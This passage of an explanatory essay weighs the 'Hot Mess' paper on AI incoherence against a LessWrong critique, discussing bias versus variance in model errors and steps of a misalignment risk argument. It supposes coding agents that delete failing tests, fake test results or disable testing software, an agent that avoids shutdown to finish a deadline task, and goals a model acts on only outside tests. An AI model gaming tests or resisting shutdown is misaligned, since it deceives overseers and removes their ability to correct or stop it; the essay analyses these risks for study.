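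When the team averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, so averaging eight would cut it to about an eighth. This works for exam answers, but an agent can't average over attempts once it has sent a payment or deleted a file.

### Consistent within a task, inconsistent between tasks

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 LessWrong post, objects that incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3 on MMLU, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. The post also argues that the word "incoherence" is misleading, because a superhuman system that made very few errors could still score as highly incoherent. In the comments, the paper's research team disputed the count but accepted part of the second point. One reply proposed "cross-sample error-consistency"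 as a more precise name, and the team revised its summary.

The narrower name matters for the argument about risk because steps 3 and 4 require an agent to be consistent while it acts, but don't require different copies to want the same thing. Suppose 30 copies of a coding agent are each told to make a program pass its tests. Ten delete the failing tests, ten write code that recognises the tests and fakes the results, and ten switch off the testing software. Every copy pursues a wrong aim steadily from start to finish, yet a comparison of the 30 attempts would count much of the error as variance.

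Developers are also training models to complete longer tasks, which the critical post cites as a reason to expect more coherence. The team replied that such training reduces the total number of errors but puts little pressure on the split between bias and variance. That defends their measure, but the total number of errors matters more for step 2. An agent that can finish a week-long project has to keep track of its goal, recover from mistakes and avoid undoing its own work. Customers want agents that do this, so developers have a reason to build coherent systems whether or not anyone tries to exploit them.

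Developers want models to be coherent in pursuing whatever goal the user sets. A model could reliably complete long projects and still give opposite answers about taxes when the wording changes, so prompt-sensitive survey answers are weak evidence against this version of step 2. Step 4 could also apply to a model with no lasting desires. An agent told to win a contract by Friday is less likely to succeed if someone shuts it down on Thursday, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown until the task ends.

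Instability between conversations does make it less likely that every copy of a model secretly works towards the same end. In its replies, the team makes this point about goals that nobody trained a model to pursue. If such goals differ between copies and change over time, the copies have less reason to cooperate.

Incoherence does less to rule out goals that come from training. If developers reward the wrong thing, every copy of the model learns it, because all copies share the same weights. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases bias could come to dominate the errors as models improve. They chose tasks where they saw no serious problem of this kind, and their method needs a known right answer, so it can't detect a goal that a model acts on only outside the test.

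### Can an incoherent system still cause harm?

Sohl-Dickstein grants that a less coherent system may be more effective. He treats effectiveness as roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction of it applied coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it scores 8, and one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30 per cent scores 30. A reader in the LessWrong discussion gives the example of Google, which is probably less unified now than when it had fewer than ten employees but can do far more. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues for this reason that researchers should pay more attention to how much influence a system has on its surroundings and less to how coherent it is.

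An incoherent system can also do damage without pursuing any goal of its own. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. Sohl-Dickstein sees one advantage in this kind of failure: people would notice the incoherence at every stage of development. A coherent system with slightly wrong aims might cooperate until its aims conflicted with ours.

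Early notice helps only if developers fix the problem before they give the system responsibility. If an agent that approves payments changes its decisions with the wording of a request, it can cause losses without having a goal of its own, because anyone who finds the right wording can use it for their own goals.
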